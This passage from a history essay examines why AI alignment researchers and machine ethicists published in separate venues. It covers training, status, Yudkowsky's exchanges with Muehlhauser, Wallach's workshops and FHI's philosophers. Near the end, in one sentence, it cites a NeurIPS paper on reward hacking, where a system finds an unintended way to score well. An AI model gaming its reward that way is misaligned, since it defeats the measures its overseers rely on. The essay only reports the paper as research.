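Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that the paper needed rewriting, but he was not convinced he should write for philosophers. He had tried to read Sobel's paper for details he could use but gave up after a couple of pages. He said his intended readers were the general public and competent researchers on artificial general intelligence, and that philosophers were "not the actual audience". Muehlhauser replied that the researchers he had in mind read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, and that philosophers' terms often made useful distinctions.

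Yudkowsky also judged philosophical work by whether it could contribute to a computer program. He would reject anything that did not assume morality could be explained by natural facts, because he thought nobody could turn it into code. Muehlhauser agreed that such work was not worth considering. A machine ethicist might have wanted to discuss that assumption before rejecting the work.

Yudkowsky's vocabulary reflected what he had taught himself. He wrote in 2004 that he had known the mathematics for his earlier ideas but not the standard names, so he had made up his own. On a mailing list, he explained his theory using expected utility, a concept from decision theory. He pointed out that in its original mathematics, one deduces what an agent wants from its decisions, not the reverse. Decision theorists would have followed this more easily than moral philosophers.

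These comments support the view that training and research questions mattered, but they also show that Yudkowsky had looked at the philosophical literature and decided it was not worth the effort. His background made that literature harder for him to work with, and he expected less benefit from it because of the question he was asking.

Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues did write for machine ethicists. The LessWrong Wiki page on Coherent Extrapolated Volition lists a later paper by Nick Tarleton subtitled "A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics". The references in the 2021 interview with the Andersons include a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky from a Springer conference volume and the book version of Soares's "The Value Learning Problem", but not Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. This suggests that having an academic version helped a paper get cited. However, the list also includes an essay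 by Yudkowsky that appeared only on a website, and the interviewers, rather than the Andersons, may have chosen the references.

### Philosophers and engineers within machine ethics

Philosophers and computer scientists built a shared literature in machine ethics despite their different training. Stenseke's 2022 paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, on the boundary between the two disciplines, became part of his doctoral thesis at Lund University, *How to build nice robots* (2025). The paper divided machine ethics into a philosophical branch, concerned with what machines ought to do and which machines people ought to build, and an engineering branch, concerned with what kind of morality people can build into a machine.

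The two branches often use the same words differently. Many philosophers call an agent autonomous only if it has free will, and they hold that only such an agent can be morally responsible. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can do a task without supervision. A philosopher and an engineer can therefore agree about everything a robot can do and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

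Stenseke warned that one discipline could take over a joint project. If engineers dominate, they may reduce a moral problem to a quantity that the program can maximise. The result may work well even though nobody has shown that it is ethical or that people need it. Philosophers, if they dominate, may insist that a moral machine needs something nobody knows how to program, such as consciousness, which leaves the engineers very little to contribute. To make such assumptions explicit, he suggested ten subjects for collaborators to discuss, including consciousness, the aim of the research and whether the technology is feasible.

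These differences are at least as great as those between a moral philosopher and a mathematician at MIRI. Yet philosophers and engineers attended the same machine ethics symposium in 2005, published in the same special issue the next year and appeared in the same edited books. They had a shared question and organisers who invited people from both disciplines, which machine ethicists and alignment researchers mostly lacked. This is evidence that training alone did not keep alignment separate from machine ethics.

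A shared symposium was a modest success. It let people meet and cite each other but did not ensure that they understood each other. Stenseke described a field full of confusion and deep disagreement, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found groups of machine ethics researchers who had little contact with one another. By 2022, Stenseke's map of the field also included work on aligning AI with human values, so some machine ethicists were at least aware of alignment.

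### When alignment gained university and company posts

If low status had been the main barrier, alignment researchers should have published more in machine ethics venues after 2015, when universities and well-known companies employed many of them. Their names and affiliations would have reassured editors, and the subject had become more respectable.

Wallach's account of the Future of Life Institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico in early 2015, suggests how far apart the groups still were. He and Moor were the only attendees who had been active in machine ethics, and he realised that most of those who spoke about "value alignment" knew little or nothing about the field. People can't avoid a field, or expect it to reject them, if they don't know it exists, so neither of the other explanations works well for these researchers.

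The conference was organised around advanced AI, and alignment researchers and computer scientists had the more prominent place there, which is also the opposite of what the first explanation suggests. Wallach recalled that he and Moor were "backbenchers", although Moor was a well-established philosopher and Wallach had co-written one of the main books on machine ethics.

Wallach then received a grant from the institute for three annual workshops on values in computer systems, which he chaired with Russell and the computer scientist Bart Selman. The workshops brought together people from AI, machine ethics, philosophy, robotics and engineering. Wallach found that the AI researchers knew very little about ethics and that the ethicists did not always understand the problems in AI. He also complained of arrogance on both sides. The workshops show that researchers from the two fields were willing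 to meet when someone organised it, but the series came late in the period and ended in about 2018.

The known examples do not show alignment papers becoming more common in machine ethics venues. Six appeared between 2009 and 2015, and only one between 2016 and 2019. The earlier rate would give about 3.4 papers in four years, and one or none would appear by chance about 14% of the time, so the fall is weak evidence of a real decline. But the status explanation predicts a rise in this later period, when alignment researchers were producing many more formal papers, and there is no sign of one.

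Alignment papers seem to have appeared mainly at AI conferences and on preprint servers. Orseau and Armstrong published their 2016 paper on safe interruption at a conference on uncertainty in AI, and Riedel and Deibel's figures imply that conference papers were a substantial part of the 2019 literature. Neither source gives the share that appeared at the leading machine learning conferences, so "mainly" is a judgement.

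Later references fit the same pattern. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite a 2022 NeurIPS paper on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, and three alignment works as preprints. The machine ethics work in their list comes mostly from journals such as *AI & Society* and *Science and Engineering Ethics*, along with books and general AI conferences. They chose these works to illustrate an argument, so the list is not a representative sample.

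Both groups could also use a new venue, the conference on AI, ethics and society that AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery held in 2018. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compared ways to train machines to behave ethically there. The sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and DeepMind's ethics group. These organisations were willing to pay for a meeting on machine ethics, but their support does not show how many alignment researchers presented papers at it.

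### FHI's philosophers

FHI's philosophers shared many of MIRI's questions but had more conventional training. Bostrom published "The Superintelligent Will" in *Minds and Machines* and wrote about preventing human extinction in *Global Policy* in 2013. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* the following year. The interview with the Andersons cites both the *Global Policy* article and *Superintelligence*.

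The comments on Muehlhauser's post show that the same subject could suit both kinds of reader. Muehlhauser asked Yudkowsky whether Bostrom's journal papers on very similar questions would need rewriting before anyone could understand them, and said he thought they would not. Yudkowsky agreed that Bostrom wrote clearly. Writing about superintelligence therefore did not have to keep alignment researchers out of philosophy journals if they knew how to write for them.

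Iason Gabriel, a later example, was a philosopher at DeepMind when *Minds and Machines* published his paper on AI, values and alignment in 2020. He argued that the task is to find principles that people with different reasonable values could accept, not to find the correct moral theory and give it to machines. DeepMind's researchers could easily publish at machine learning conferences, but Gabriel chose a journal that machine ethicists had used since the field's early years.

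Both cases suggest that training influenced the choice of venue even when the question was about alignment. But Bostrom also worked at Oxford, where colleagues could read his drafts and journal articles counted towards an academic reputation. His training and his workplace encouraged the same choice, so the comparison with MIRI doesn't show how much each mattered. Armstrong, a mathematician at FHI, sent his paper on anthropic decision theory to seven philosophy journals. In his case the subject or the workplace seems to have mattered more than his training.

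### What else changed after 2015

The rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could explain much of alignment researchers' move to AI conferences. It gave them systems on which to test their ideas, which changed the questions they could study and the training they needed. They also needed reviewers who understood the experiments. Machine ethicists mostly worked with logic, as Hibbard had complained in 2005, so few of their usual reviewers would have been able to judge such work.

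The leading machine learning conferences were also more prestigious than most machine ethics venues, so researchers who chose them after 2015 may have cared a great deal about status. Their choice is evidence against the claim that low status kept alignment researchers out of machine ethics, but they may still have sought status elsewhere.

The later researchers were often different people, too. Many of those at DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley had trained in computer science and came to alignment after it had become more respectable. Their publications do not show where Yudkowsky or the early workshop participants would have published if they had held the same jobs. A better test would follow individuals who moved from independent institutes to universities or companies and compare where they published before and after.

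Finally, both fields were so small before 2015 that a few people could make a large difference. Shulman was an author of three of the first five alignment papers known to have appeared in shared venues. If Bostrom had stayed at Yale, he and Wallach might have spent years in the same working group without any change in either's training or research questions.
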